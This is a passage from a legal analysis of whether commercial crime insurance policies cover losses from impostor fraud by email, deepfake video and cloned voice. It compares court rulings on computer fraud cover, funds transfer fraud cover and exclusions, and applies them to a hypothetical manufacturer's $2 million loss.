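Pestmaster's contractor, however, had real permission to take the money and stole it afterward. Moore distinguished the case because everything done on a computer was legitimate and the fraud took place without one. The Ninth Circuit has since drawn a similar distinction in *Ernst & Haas Mgmt. Co. v. Hiscox*. According to the court staff's summary, the facts of Pestmaster were "dispositively different" and the trial judge was wrong to rely on its "embezzlement-based analysis". *Commercial Crime Policy Covers Loss Involving Fraudulent Email* reports that the court also refused to limit the cover to unauthorized computer use such as hacking.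 Pestmaster is therefore poor authority for denying an impersonation victim's claim, even in the circuit that decided it.

Apache is a stronger precedent against the manufacturer because it did involve an impostor. The Fifth Circuit gave several reasons for calling the email incidental. Apache owed the money to its supplier, so "the invoices, not the email, were the reason for the funds transfers". Apache had also checked the request carelessly, by calling a number that the criminals supplied. The manufacturer can distinguish its claim on the first point, since it did not owe the money and paid only because of the deception. Its position is worse than Apache's on the second, because its employees made no callback.

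The Fifth Circuit also relied on agreement among courts, which has largely gone. It was predicting how Texas courts would rule, and they prefer insurance wording to mean the same thing in every state. In 2016, most of the decisions it reviewed went against cover. Apart from Apache's own win in the trial court, only Owens, Schine & Nicola had treated emails alone as computer fraud, and the Connecticut court had vacated that ruling. The Sixth Circuit's decision in 2018 and the Ninth Circuit's in Ernst & Haas in 2022 ended this uniformity. The Ernst & Haas policy covered loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer", just as Apache's did. A Texas judge could still prefer the Fifth Circuit's reading of the words, but would have to defend it on its merits.

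### When a loss is direct

New York courts generally treat a loss as "direct" if the fraud was its proximate cause, meaning a close enough cause even if other people had to act in between. On that basis, the Second Circuit readily found that Medidata's loss was direct, even though its own employees made the transfer. The spoofed emails started the chain of events, and the employees wired the money the same day, believing they were acting for a senior executive.

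The Eleventh Circuit, applying Georgia law in InComm, was stricter. A result is direct only if it follows "straightaway, immediately, and without any intervention or interruption". The court set out InComm's loss in four steps:

1. The fraudsters redeemed a voucher more than once.
2. InComm sent the matching sum to a bank account held for cardholders.
3. A cardholder bought something.
4. The bank paid the merchant.

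InComm argued it lost the money at step 2, when it sent the funds to the bank. But it had once stopped $1.9 million from leaving the account after that point, without telling the bank for nearly a month. The court therefore placed the loss at step 4, the "point of no return". That step could come weeks or even years after the fraud, which was too late for the loss to count as direct.

An insurer could try the same argument against the manufacturer. The bank sent the $2 million at 11:30 in the morning, and the criminals did not move all of it abroad until the afternoon, so a recall might have worked for a few hours. But InComm could stop its money itself, while the manufacturer could only ask banks and the FBI for help. The manufacturer lost control of its money at 11:30, 75 minutes after the video call began. Moore placed the point of no return in American Tooling Center at the same stage,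 when the company sent the money to the impostor.

Under the strict definition, the employees' own acts could still count as interruptions. One employee entered the payment and another approved it, and the Michigan trial judge would probably have regarded both acts as intervening events. A convincing deepfake makes that view harder to defend. If both employees acted only because one of them had apparently just spoken to the finance chief, treating their acts as independent causes is artificial.

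On the strict view, an employee who checks badly or doesn't check at all has supplied an intervening event. The Fifth Circuit held a botched callback against Apache, and the Michigan trial judge counted the lack of any check against American Tooling Center.

### Policies that require interference with a computer system

Unlike the Travelers policy, Medidata's policy covered transfers that resulted from a "Computer Violation", meaning the fraudulent entry of data into a computer system or a fraudulent change to its data or program logic. A policyholder with this wording has to show that the criminal entered or changed something in a computer system.

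Medidata could do so because of how the criminal spoofed its email. An email carries the sender's address in two places, on an outer "envelope" that mail servers read and in an inner "letter" that the recipient sees. The criminal left the true address on the envelope and put the president's address in the letter. Gmail, which Medidata used, matched the address in the letter to one in its list of contacts and displayed the president's name and picture.

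The insurer objected that anyone could send email to that inbox and that Gmail had filled in the president's details as it normally does. It relied on Universal American, a 2015 decision of New York's highest court. Simpson Thacher's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Coverage Under Computer Fraud Provision* (2017) explains that the decision limited similar cover to unauthorized access, excluding false information submitted by an authorized user. The Second Circuit still ruled for Medidata, holding that the spoofing code had entered the email system and altered what it displayed. This was an attack on the "computer system qua computer system", meaning the system itself, unlike the fraud on Universal American.

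This reasoning probably does not extend to a faked video meeting in which nobody altered a system. The policyholder still has a reasonable argument from the definitions. Medidata's policy defined data as any "representation of information", and defined a computer system to include computers and connected communication facilities that the business merely "utilized". A false video stream is a representation of information, and the criminal fraudulently sends it into a service that the business is using. Medidata's insurer also argued that the software had worked normally, but it lost the case.

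But Gmail attached the president's picture because it had misidentified the sender as the president. The meeting software in the manufacturer's case relayed the picture it received and correctly logged a guest from an outside account. Only the employee was fooled, which makes the case look more like Universal American, where people who were allowed to submit claims submitted false ones. The insurer has the stronger argument on this point.

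The two emails the manufacturer received do not bring the loss within the computer fraud cover, because they came from a look-alike address that its email system displayed correctly. Medidata would be a much closer precedent if the criminals had spoofed a number so that a calling app displayed the finance chief's name and photograph, or had joined the meeting through the finance chief's hijacked account.

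American Tooling Center is a more useful precedent than Medidata, even though Medidata's facts are more similar. The D&O Diary (2018) suggested that American Tooling Center might help policyholders more because it depended less on exactly how the criminal had manipulated an email program. In comments published by United Policyholders, a lawyer named Schwartz went further and called Medidata an "aberration" resting on atypical policy language. Both points apply more strongly to a video meeting, where the criminal may not have manipulated any program.

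### The manufacturer's claim on each reading

Suppose the manufacturer's policy has the Travelers wording. The manufacturer's best argument is that the emails and the meeting were a single deception, which the criminals carried out entirely by computer. They emailed the invitation, appeared on the employee's laptop and emailed the bank details. The manufacturer owed nothing and had no other reason to pay, and it sent the money within two hours of the first message. American Tooling Center won even though the criminals used only emails, the correspondence lasted weeks and the company really owed the invoices.

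The insurer's strongest argument is that the manufacturer lost its money to a confidence trick rather than to computer fraud. Nobody interfered with the manufacturer's computers or its bank account. Two authorized employees sent a real instruction, and either could have stopped the fraud with one telephone call. Nearly all business now involves meetings and emails, so if their use were enough to make a loss computer fraud, the clause would cover almost every fraud. The insurer can also argue that the policy has separate social engineering cover for this kind of loss.

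The manufacturer probably loses under the strict reading of Apache and the 2017 Michigan ruling. It has a better argument than Apache had because there was no real invoice, but this would not help before a judge who requires hacking or an unauthorized transfer. It would then collect nothing under computer fraud cover and have to rely on its other cover.

Under the Sixth Circuit's broad reading, the loss passes all four tests, and the insurer owes $1.95 million after the retention unless an exclusion or condition bars payment. For this wording, that reading now has the stronger support, in a published appeal decision that a second appeals court has followed. If the fraud had used only a cloned voice on an ordinary telephone, with no emails, the case under the same policy would be much closer, and the manufacturer might well lose even before a sympathetic court.

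Fewer policies may now have such open wording. By July 2018, many insurers had amended their policies to exclude business email compromise or cover it separately, according to Covington's *Federal Courts of Appeals Clarify Scope of Computer Fraud Coverage* (2018). In the Ninth Circuit's *Cachet Financial Services v. Berkley Insurance Company* (2026), an exclusion for acting on fraudulent instructions barred an otherwise viable claim.

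## Testing the loss against funds transfer fraud cover

If the computer fraud claim fails, the manufacturer can still argue that its loss was funds transfer fraud. The two covers share the $5 million limit, so this claim is also worth $1.95 million. Funds transfer fraud cover doesn't require the criminal to use a computer, so it is especially useful to a business whose employee heard a cloned voice on an ordinary telephone line.

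The typical covered loss is one in which a criminal poses as the business and tells its bank to pay. Chubb and its affiliate Federal used a wording of this kind that three courts interpreted between 2017 and 2020. It covered direct loss from fraudulent instructions "issued to a financial institution" to pay money from the policyholder's account "without an insured's knowledge or consent". The instructions could be written, electronic or by telephone. The policyholder had to prove three things besides a direct loss:

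1. Someone instructed the bank to pay from the policyholder's account.
2. That instruction was fraudulent.
3. The policyholder neither knew of it nor consented to it.

In most impersonation frauds, an employee tricked by the criminal contacts the bank, and that employee knows about the payment. The claim then depends on whether the policy also covers false instructions sent to the business. If it doesn't, the policyholder has to persuade a judge that a deceived employee's knowledge and consent don't count.

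### The Brick Warehouse

The fraud on The Brick, a Canadian furniture and electronics retailer, began with two phone calls in August 2010. The caller told the accounts payable department that he was new at Toshiba and was missing some payment details, and an employee faxed him payment documents. When he called again a few days later, the same employee explained how to have his email address added to receive payment notices, according to Kratz.

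On August 20 another employee received an email from "R. Silbers", supposedly Toshiba's controller. The email said that Toshiba had moved from the Bank of Montreal to the Royal Bank of Canada and gave a new account number, according to Blaney McMurtry's *The Brick*. Four days later someone phoned the same employee to confirm the change. The employee followed The Brick's standard procedure for new bank details, and a colleague reviewed the paperwork, but nobody contacted Toshiba. The Brick then paid ten Toshiba invoices, totaling about $338,000, into the criminals' account.

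In September a caller claiming to represent Sealy, a mattress maker, asked for a similar change and gave the same account number. The Brick's payment system rejected the duplicate. An employee then called the phone number in the fake Toshiba email and was told that Toshiba and Sealy had merged. The Brick discovered the fraud on September 10, when the real Toshiba asked about its unpaid invoices. The Brick recovered about $114,000, which left a loss of $224,475.

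Chubb refused to pay because an authorized employee had instructed the bank. In June 2017 Justice Fraser of the Alberta Court of Queen's Bench agreed. Field Law's *The Brick Warehouse LP v Chubb Insurance Company Of Canada* (2017) quotes the judgment at length. The Brick had argued that the court should look at the fraud as a whole because the policy covered funds transfer fraud "by a third party". Fraser replied that the definition of that fraud concerned instructions to the bank.

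The policy did not define "consent", so Justice Fraser used a dictionary meaning, "permission for something to happen". The employee had permitted the bank to transfer the money. The policy did not mention "informed consent", and Fraser thought that even resolving any doubt against Chubb would not help the policyholder.

Fraser also held that even without consent, the claim would fail because no third party had made the transfer. Nobody had forced or threatened the employee, who was "simply a pawn in the fraudster's scheme". That description supports The Brick's argument more than Chubb's, because it implies that the fraudster controlled the transfer. But the ruling doesn't depend on it, because the policy covered instructions sent to a bank and the criminals had sent theirs only to The Brick.

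The Ontario Bar Association's article called the decision "wholly unremarkable" because the judge had given ordinary words their ordinary meaning. That fairly describes the method, but the American support for the result was weaker than it looked. The rulings Fraser cited included an early order in Medidata's lawsuit, and about three weeks after Fraser's decision, the New York court ruled for Medidata.

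Sidhu (2017), in *Cyber Liability*, defends the result on a different ground, that the parties would not have expected cover where the business could have verified the new details. The Brick could have called Toshiba, but the clause did not mention verification. On Fraser's reading, a business that verified everything and still paid a criminal would also lose its claim.

### Later Canadian decisions

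In September 2020, a Quebec court followed The Brick in Future Electronics v. Chubb. Criminals posing as a supplier's chief financial officer had emailed, and occasionally telephoned, accounts staff at an electronics distributor's Singapore subsidiary. The staff changed the supplier's bank details, and the company sent the criminals nearly $2.7 million to pay four genuine invoices. The policy had limits of $25 million each for computer fraud and funds transfer fraud, but only $50,000 for social engineering. Chubb sent a check for $50,000, which the company refused.

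Justice Courchesne held that the company had known of and consented to the payments. Meckbach (2020) reports that an employee authorized them and two superiors reviewed and approved them. The computer fraud claim also failed, partly because the policy required an "unlawful taking" through a computer. The company could therefore recover less than 2% of its loss.

Courchesne also relied on the structure of the policy. Robinson Sheppard Shapiro, the firm that represented Chubb, explains in *Future Electronics v. Chubb Insurance* (2020) that the judge read the two larger covers in light of the social engineering endorsement and found them mutually exclusive. An insurer could use this argument against the manufacturer, which also has a separate, smaller cover for this kind of fraud.

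The argument is weaker because Chubb's endorsement did not apply to losses that the computer fraud or funds transfer fraud cover already insured. Such a provision can mean that the drafters expected some overlap and wanted the larger cover to apply first. The endorsement's existence is then a weak reason to read the larger cover narrowly, unless that cover's wording is unclear. In Future Electronics the wording was fairly clear, so the judge would probably have reached the same result without the endorsement.

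Canadian courts have sided with the policyholder in at least one claim of this kind. A Quebec agricultural cooperative, La Coop fédérée (later Sollio), fell for a phishing scam and ordered its bank to send about US$4.9 million to an account in Hong Kong. Palef (2020), in *Cyber Liability Insurance Coverage Dispute Heads to the Supreme Court of Canada*, explains that the cooperative's fraud insurer paid the full limit of CA$1 million. Its property insurer refused to pay, but the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered it to pay almost CA$5 million more. The property policy covered all property unless an exclusion applied, and none did.

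The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that result in a two-paragraph judgment in December 2020. *Supreme Court clarifies risk of loss due to fraudulent EFTs* (Richter, Geva and colleagues, 2020) reports that the judgment confirmed that the customer, rather than the bank, bears the loss when a scam leads the customer to order a payment. An insurer might cite this to show that a tricked customer's order is still the customer's own. The cooperative's order was treated that way in its dispute with the bank, but it still recovered under its property policy because that policy did not require the payment to have been made without its knowledge or consent.

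The Brick and Future Electronics are trial court decisions, so an appeal court in any province could disagree with them. For now, a Canadian business with the Chubb wording would probably lose a claim under this cover if its own employee instructed the bank to make the transfer.

### Three claims by an accounting firm

Fraser relied on the Ninth Circuit's *Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal Insurance Co* (2017), in which a California accounting firm claimed under three insuring agreements and lost on all of them. The firm managed money for clients, who gave it power of attorney over their bank accounts. A criminal took over one client's email account and used it to request a $94,280 wire to Malaysia and, a day later, a $98,485 wire to Singapore. An employee sent both and emailed confirmations to the client's account, where the criminal could read them. When a third request came from a different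 address, the employee phoned the client and learned that all three were fraudulent.

The firm repaid its client and, after some recoveries, had a net loss of nearly $100,000. Blaney McMurtry's *Ninth Circuit Finds No Coverage Under Crime Policy for Client Funds Lost* (2017) notes that the trial judge had found no direct loss to the firm. The appeals court did not decide that question and instead examined each insuring agreement.

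The first covered "Forgery or alteration of a Financial Instrument". The firm argued that "financial instrument" limited only the word "alteration", so that forgery of any document would be covered. The court held that the phrase limited both words, and that emails asking for a wire were not instruments like checks or drafts. The definition covered checks, drafts and "similar written promises, orders or directions to pay", so a cloned voice would fit it even less well than an email because nothing is in writing.

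The firm's computer fraud cover required an unauthorized "entry into" its computer system, or the introduction of instructions that spread themselves through it, as a virus does. The court held that sending an email was not entry and that the instructions were just text in three emails. A business with this wording would also struggle to claim for a loss from a faked video meeting, unless the criminal had broken into its system.

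The court held that the funds transfer fraud cover did not apply, an answer Fraser later adopted. The firm did not know that the emailed instructions were fraudulent, but "it did know about the wire transfers". The fraudulent instructions sent to the firm did not trigger the cover either, because the policy required them to go to a financial institution and an accounting firm isn't one. The decision is unpublished, so other judges in the circuit need not follow it.

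### When the policy covers instructions to the business

Principle Solutions, an American technology staffing company, lost $1.717 million in a fraud that closely resembles the manufacturer's. One morning in July 2015, its controller got an email that seemed to come from a managing director. It described a secret acquisition and told her to deal only with a lawyer named Mark Leach. Someone using that name emailed five minutes later and then sent details of a bank account in China. He also said by phone that the managing director had approved the payment. A colleague set up the wire transfer and the controller approved it.

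Wells Fargo, the company's bank, then held the payment. Its fraud department emailed a warning about impostors posing as executives and advised the controller to verify the request with the person who had made it. The bank also asked how Leach had received the wire instructions. The controller asked Leach, who said the managing director had given them to him by telephone. She passed this on to the bank, which released the money at 11:21. The next day the real managing director told her he had not been in the office.

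The company's policy with Ironshore covered loss "resulting directly from" a fraudulent instruction directing a financial institution to pay. The Eleventh Circuit's *Principle Solutions Group, LLC v. Ironshore Indemnity, Inc* (2019) sets out the policy's three definitions of a fraudulent instruction. The first two, much like the Chubb wording, concerned false electronic, telephone or written instructions that appeared to come from the business. The third covered an instruction "initially received by" the business that purported to come from an employee but came from someone else. That instruction could arrive by computer, telephone or "other electronic or written" means.

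The trial judge ruled for Principle Solutions in 2016, finding the policy ambiguous about events between the fraud and the payment. According to Mondaq, the judge thought Ironshore's reading would make the cover "almost pointless", because a company can act only through its officers and employees. Ironshore also tried to introduce a "cyber deception" endorsement as an example of the cover Principle Solutions should have bought. The judge excluded it because it was not part of the policy, unlike the endorsement in Future Electronics, which was therefore far more relevant.

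The Eleventh Circuit affirmed the ruling in 2019 and went further, finding the wording clear. Ironshore had argued that the managing director's email lacked the details needed to direct a payment, and that the email with those details came from Leach, a supposed lawyer who was not an employee. The court rejected this "divide-and-conquer approach" because the first email had given Leach authority to supply the details, so the two emails formed a single instruction. The victims in the New York indictment could make the same argument, since a fake chief executive allegedly referred employees to a fake lawyer.

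Ironshore also argued that the loss did not result "directly" from the instruction, because the controller's talks with Leach and the bank came in between. The court held that "resulting directly from" required only a proximate cause. Both sets of talks were foreseeable, and the criminals had prepared for them by telling the controller to deal only with Leach. A year earlier, in InComm, the same court had read the same phrase more strictly, also under Georgia law. Principle Solutions is the better guide in that circuit because it is a published precedent and InComm is unpublished.

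Judge Tjoflat dissented on one point. He agreed that the email was a fraudulent instruction and that it had caused the controller to approve the wire. But he thought a jury should decide whether the bank's warning broke the chain of causation, because the controller by then had notice of possible fraud and a chance to stop it. He also worried that the majority's approach would leave the word "directly" with no effect. That concern has some force where an employee overrides an explicit warning, but the manufacturer's bank gave no warning.

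The Ninth Circuit followed *Principle Solutions* in 2022 in *Ernst and Haas Management Company, Inc. v. Hiscox, Inc* (FindLaw). An accounts clerk at a property management company received emails that seemed to come from the managing broker, and she wired $50,000 and then $150,000. A request for $470,000 made her suspicious, so she emailed the real broker, who had asked for none of the payments.

Hiscox argued that the emails had gone to the company, not the bank. The court reasoned that the third part of the policy's definition, which was nearly identical to Ironshore's, would be superfluous if the criminal had to contact the bank. Because the trial judge had dismissed the lawsuit at the start, the appeals court assumed that the company's account of the facts was true when it sent the case back. In March 2022, the full court declined to rehear the appeal, according to Miller Nash's *The Ninth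 Circuit Hooks a California Policyholder Win Under a Commercial Crime*.

The ruling covers only the company's 2012 policy. Hiscox had based its denial partly on a 2019 version, which the company said reduced its cover without the notice that California law requires. After each renewal, a business should therefore check whether its policy still includes the third part of the definition and, if not, whether the insurer gave proper notice.

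### Differences in wording and differences between judges

Most of the conflict between these cases comes from the policies.

| Case | Impostor posed as | False instructions that the policy covered | Result on funds transfer fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Brick | Supplier | Instructions to a bank | Insurer won |
| Taylor & Lieberman | Client | Instructions to a bank | Insurer won |
| Future Electronics | Supplier | Instructions to a bank | Insurer won |
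| Medidata | President and outside lawyer | Instructions supposedly issued by the business | Policyholder won at trial |
| Principle Solutions | Managing director and outside lawyer | Instructions to a bank, or to the business from a supposed employee | Policyholder won |
| Ernst & Haas | Managing broker | Instructions to a bank, or to the business from a supposed employee | Policyholder won on appeal; case sent back |

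The outcome depends heavily on the policy's wording, as swapping the two policies shows. Under the Ironshore policy, The Brick would probably still have lost, because the third part of the definition required the impostor to pose as an employee of The Brick, and its impostors claimed to work for Toshiba. Under the Chubb policy, the courts that decided The Brick and Taylor & Lieberman would have rejected Principle Solutions' claim because its controller knew about the wire.

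Medidata is the exception, and it reflects a real disagreement between judges. Its insurer was Federal, as in Taylor & Lieberman, and its employees also sent the money themselves. But the New York trial judge held that their knowledge and consent did not make the transfer valid because the criminals had obtained both by a trick, and wrote that "larceny by trick is still larceny". The Second Circuit affirmed Medidata's win under its computer fraud cover, so the funds transfer ruling has only a trial judge's authority.

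Judges also differ in how they treat an employee's authority. In Ernst & Haas, the Ninth Circuit said that "initiating a wire transfer is not the same as authorizing a payment", and that it is circular to treat a fraud as authorized when it succeeds. The court was discussing computer fraud cover, but policyholders with the Chubb wording can make the same argument. The court's reasoning makes Taylor & Lieberman look less secure in its own circuit, although the court did not overrule it and the clause about knowledge and consent was different.

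### Three ways to use a cloned voice

A criminal might clone the finance chief's voice, telephone the bank and order a transfer. This loss fits both wordings because the bank received a fraudulent telephone instruction from outside the business, and nobody at the business knew about it. In The Brick, Fraser said the retailer needed to prove this kind of fraud, in which a bank acts on instructions from someone impersonating the company.

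The business may not need its insurer in that case, because an American bank may have to refund a payment that its customer never ordered. Whether it must can depend on the security procedure the customer agreed to. The insurance claim also becomes harder if the bank calls the business to check the payment and reaches an employee whom the criminals have also deceived. If that employee confirms the payment, an insurer with the Chubb wording can argue that the business knew about it and consented.

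More often, the criminal uses the cloned voice to deceive an employee, who then instructs the bank. Under the Chubb wording, a claim for this loss fails in courts that follow The Brick, however convincing the voice was. It has a chance only before a judge who accepts the Medidata reasoning. Under the Ironshore wording, the claim should succeed if the cloned voice was that of an employee of the business. Ironshore's definition includes telephone instructions, so the claim should succeed even though a call on an ordinary line may fail the test for computer fraud.

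That result depends on whom the criminal imitates. Imitating a supplier or client falls outside the third part of the definition. Imitating an executive of a parent company, as in the British energy case, may fall outside it too, depending on how the policy defines "employee". A loss to a fake outside lawyer is covered only if a fake employee first vouched for the lawyer, as in Principle Solutions.

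Finally, the criminal might use the voice to get login details. Posing as the finance chief or a technician from the bank, the criminal persuades an employee to read out a one-time code, then logs in and makes the payment. The bank has received a fraudulent electronic instruction from an outsider, so the loss should fit both wordings. The employee knew that someone wanted a code but not that money would leave the account. McMillan's *Cybercrime Insurance Coverage Caselaw* (2017) reads The Brick as denying cover unless the fraudsters initiate the transfer themselves, as the criminal does here.

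The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pestmaster Services, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty & Surety Co. of America* (2016) gives this claim some support. The court refused funds transfer cover for payments that Pestmaster had expressly authorized, but told the trial judge to consider cover for two days of allegedly unauthorized payments. The insurer will argue that the employee handed over the code willingly. That argument is weak because this clause concerns knowledge of the payment instruction, though an exclusion might still apply.

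Many companies require two people to release a large payment, which can make these categories harder to tell apart. Suppose the criminal enters a payment with a stolen login and then, in the finance chief's voice, asks a second employee to approve it. The criminal created the instruction, but the bank acted only after a real employee released it. An insurer with the Chubb wording would argue that, through the employee's approval, the business knew of and consented to the payment. The bank's logs therefore matter even when nobody disputes the fraud.

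### The manufacturer's claim

The fake finance chief spoke to the manufacturer's employee, and two employees then gave the bank its only instruction. If the policy has the Chubb wording, the manufacturer probably recovers nothing under this cover, because the employee who entered the $2 million payment and the colleague who released it both knew the amount and the account. The use of video doesn't change what they told the bank.

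Under the Ironshore wording, the manufacturer has a very good claim. The finance chief is an employee in the ordinary sense, though the policy's definition needs checking. The manufacturer received the false instruction by email and video, both of which are electronic. The bank details also came from the supposed finance chief, so the insurer can't treat the instruction as coming partly from an employee and partly from an outsider. The fraud took about two hours from the first email to the payment, similar to the time taken at Principle Solutions, but the manufacturer's bank gave no warning. Unless an exclusion or condition prevents payment, the insurer owes $1.95 million.

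This claim is also safer than the computer fraud claim because it avoids the dispute over hacking, and the third part of the definition plainly includes cases where an employee acts on the false instruction. If the criminals had used only a cloned voice on an ordinary telephone, the computer fraud claim would be doubtful, but this one would be nearly as strong.

### Does a perfect imitation remove consent?

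Under the Chubb wording, the manufacturer has to argue that its employees' consent did not count. It could say that they agreed to carry out an order from the finance chief, and that no such order existed. The law often treats agreement obtained by fraud as no real agreement, as the Medidata judge did. A perfect imitation seems to strengthen this argument, because an employee who cannot tell the fake from the real person has no meaningful chance to refuse.

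The insurer would answer that the quality of a deception does not change who instructed the bank. A crude email and a flawless video call can lead to the same entry in the bank's records. If cover depended on how convincing the fake was, a court would have to assess that, often without a recording. Two businesses with identical policies and losses could then get different results because one had met a better impostor, and there is no basis for that distinction in the policy wording.

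The word "knowledge" is an even bigger obstacle. In ordinary English, a payment is made without someone's knowledge or consent only if the person neither knew about it nor agreed to it. So even if fraud cancels the consent, the insurer can still argue that the employees knew the bank would send $2 million. The manufacturer can reply that its employees did not know the fact that mattered, that the money was going to a criminal. The Ninth Circuit rejected essentially the same argument in Taylor & Lieberman when it distinguished knowledge of the fraud from knowledge of the transfer.

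Fraser's remark about threats helps the manufacturer a little. The judge pointed out that nobody had used violence against The Brick's employee, which suggests that an order given under threat might count as the criminal's own. But an employee who pays under threat knows more about what is happening than one who has been fooled, so if a threat could make the employee's act the criminal's, it is not obvious why a deception could not. Fraser did not have to decide that question, however, and the reply about knowledge would remain.

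A more promising argument is that the employees may have lacked the power to consent for the company. The clause refers to the knowledge or consent of the insured, which is the company, and not every employee can approve every payment on its behalf. If the manufacturer's rules had required the finance chief's approval for any payment above $1 million, the employees could not have authorized $2 million themselves, and the only approval that could have authorized it was fake. The court reasoned similarly in Ernst & Haas, saying that neither the clerk nor the payee "was ever properly authorized to pay anyone" the $200,000.

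This argument is also weak in the example, because the colleague who released the payment had authority to approve it. It would have been weak for Future Electronics too, where two superiors approved the payments. A business with the Chubb wording should check its payment limits and bank mandates before conceding that its employees consented on its behalf. If those documents required approval from the person the criminals imitated, the business can reasonably argue that it never consented, though it must still overcome the employees' knowledge of the transfer.

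## Checking the exclusions

Even if a loss fits computer fraud or funds transfer fraud cover, an exclusion can bar payment. The insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies. Courts read exclusions narrowly but must enforce clear and specific ones, as Judge Moore noted of Michigan law in the Sixth Circuit's *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2018).

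Most of the relevant exclusions depend on what the employee did, so the quality of the fake does not matter. A few depend on how the instruction arrived, and under those a business deceived by a voice on the telephone may have a stronger claim than one deceived by an email.

### Voluntary parting

In *Midlothian Enters., Inc. v. Owners Ins. Co.* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia held that a voluntary parting exclusion barred the claim. Hackers used the company president's own email account to ask an employee to wire money, supposedly to buy a membership interest in another company. Sending such wires was part of her job, and she sent $42,302.46 to a bank account in Alabama.

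The insurer, Owners, conceded that an endorsement covering money applied to the loss. But the endorsement excluded loss resulting from the policyholder, or anyone acting on its authority, "being induced by any dishonest act to voluntarily part with" property. The judge held that the employee had acted voluntarily, because she was authorized to make such transfers and sent the money freely once she believed the request.

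Midlothian argued that a victim of fraud can never act voluntarily. According to Hinshaw's *Coverage for Phishing Loss Precluded by Voluntary Parting Exclusion* (2020), the judge answered that covering a fraudulently authorized payment would make the exclusion meaningless. That seems right, because the exclusion applies only to people who were induced by a dishonest act to hand something over.

A convincing deepfake therefore fits the exclusion as well as a crude email does, and if anything better, because an employee who has just seen the finance chief's face has fewer doubts about paying. The exclusion is harder to apply when a criminal uses a cloned voice to get a one-time code from an employee and then makes the payment alone, because the employee willingly gave up the code but not the money.

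Whether the exclusion applies depends more on its place in the policy than on the quality of the fake. The 2015 Insurance Services Office form, reproduced in PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial Crime Coverage Form* (2015), uses almost the same words as the Owners endorsement, but its exclusion modifies only three insuring agreements, those for theft, robbery and safe burglary on the premises and for losses in transit. The exclusion doesn't apply to the cover for computer and funds transfer fraud, so an insurer using that form cannot cite it against a claim under that cover.

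An American business has little prospect of recovering from its property insurer instead, although the Quebec cooperative did. Big I, a trade association for independent insurance agents, points out that a standard American property form excludes losses from voluntarily parting with property when induced by "any fraudulent scheme, trick, device or false pretense". Midlothian's basic policy didn't cover money at all.

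In 2022, a Texas appeals court refused to apply a voluntary parting exclusion after a fraudster posing as an employee of Reliance Property Management requested wire transfers by email. The court found that the exclusion conflicted with an endorsement that granted cover, according to Simpson Thacher's *Texas Appellate Court Rules That Voluntary Parting Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage* (2022). The same argument should protect social engineering cover, which would be almost worthless if it excluded every payment that a deceived employee makes willingly. The argument is weaker for computer fraud cover, which would still pay for hacking even if the exclusion applied.

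### Data that an authorized person enters

Travelers has used an exclusion that applies to typing in payment details. Its "Exclusion G" bars coverage for any loss that results, even indirectly, from "the input of Electronic Data" by someone authorized to use the policyholder's computer system. In 2018 two federal appeals courts interpreted it and reached opposite results.

In the Ninth Circuit case *Aqua Star (USA) Corp. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety* (2018), a fraudster gave Aqua Star false bank details for a supplier. Employees entered the details into the company's computers and sent four payments totaling $713,890, according to the National Law Review. The court assumed that the policy covered this kind of computer fraud but held that Exclusion G barred the claim because employees with authority to use the system had entered the data.

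Aqua Star argued that the exclusion was aimed at employees who abuse their access. Mooney, a lawyer who reviewed the case, reports that the trial judge rejected this because the wording has no such limit. Aqua Star also relied on a Washington rule that can preserve cover when a covered cause sets off an excluded one. The Ninth Circuit found only one cause, computer fraud, and said that describing it a second way did not create another.

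Three months later, the Sixth Circuit held in American Tooling Center that the same exclusion did not apply. The policy's definition of "Electronic Data" left out information that provides "instructions or directions to a Computer System". Moore reasoned that when the treasurer typed the criminal's bank details into the bank's portal, the keystrokes were instructions to the computer to send those details to the bank, so they were not electronic data under the policy. Moore conceded that this definition was arguably narrower than the ordinary meaning, but Travelers had chosen to write its own.

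The Sixth Circuit's opinion is a published precedent and deals with the definition, which the Ninth Circuit's short, unpublished ruling does not mention. But Moore's reasoning is strained. Almost anything a person types is in some sense an instruction to a computer, so under that reading the exclusion would apply to very little.

One way to reconcile the cases is by their facts. Aqua Star's employees changed payment information on their own company's computers, while American Tooling Center's treasurer typed the details into a bank's portal. A judge could call the first entering data and the second giving an instruction, although the Ninth Circuit also counted authorizing the wires as data entry. A business whose policy has this wording should find out whether its staff saved the criminal's account in its own accounting system before paying.

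It doesn't matter under Exclusion G whether the employee acted on an email, a cloned voice or a video meeting, because the keystrokes are the same. It could matter under the Travelers policy's Exclusion H, which concerns "forged, altered or fraudulent documents or written instruments" used as source material for electronic data. An email may count as a document, but a spoken instruction is hard to describe as one. Moore rejected Exclusion H for the same reason as Exclusion G, without deciding whether the emails were documents.

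Travelers also cited Exclusion R, which excludes money given up "in any exchange or purchase, whether or not fraudulent", and argued that American Tooling Center had paid for goods. Moore answered that the company had received nothing from the impostor in exchange.

The 2015 Insurance Services Office form has a different exclusion, which applies when someone with authorized access to the system makes a *fraudulent* entry or change of data. An honest employee who types in a criminal's bank details has not obviously made a fraudulent entry, so Aqua Star's argument about rogue employees would be stronger under this form. But another exclusion in the form deals with honest employees directly.

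### Exclusions for fraudulent instructions

For computer and funds transfer fraud, the 2015 form excludes loss from an employee or a bank "acting upon any instruction" to pay money if the instruction "proves to be fraudulent". The word "any" includes instructions given by email, telephone or video. The 2022 edition has an exclusion under the same heading, but IRMI's *Need to Know Major Changes to the ISO Commercial Crime Program* warns that some of that year's extensive rewording changed the coverage, so a business should read the edition in its own policy.

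The 2015 exclusion has an exception for instructions that the funds transfer fraud cover insures. According to PropertyCasualty360, these include false instructions supposedly sent by the business, and instructions supposedly sent by an employee but actually sent by someone else without the employee's knowledge. The second kind resembles the part of the Ironshore definition on which Principle Solutions won its case, so a business whose employee obeyed a fake executive should check the full definition before accepting that the exclusion bars its claim. The exception doesn't help if the fraudster posed as a supplier.

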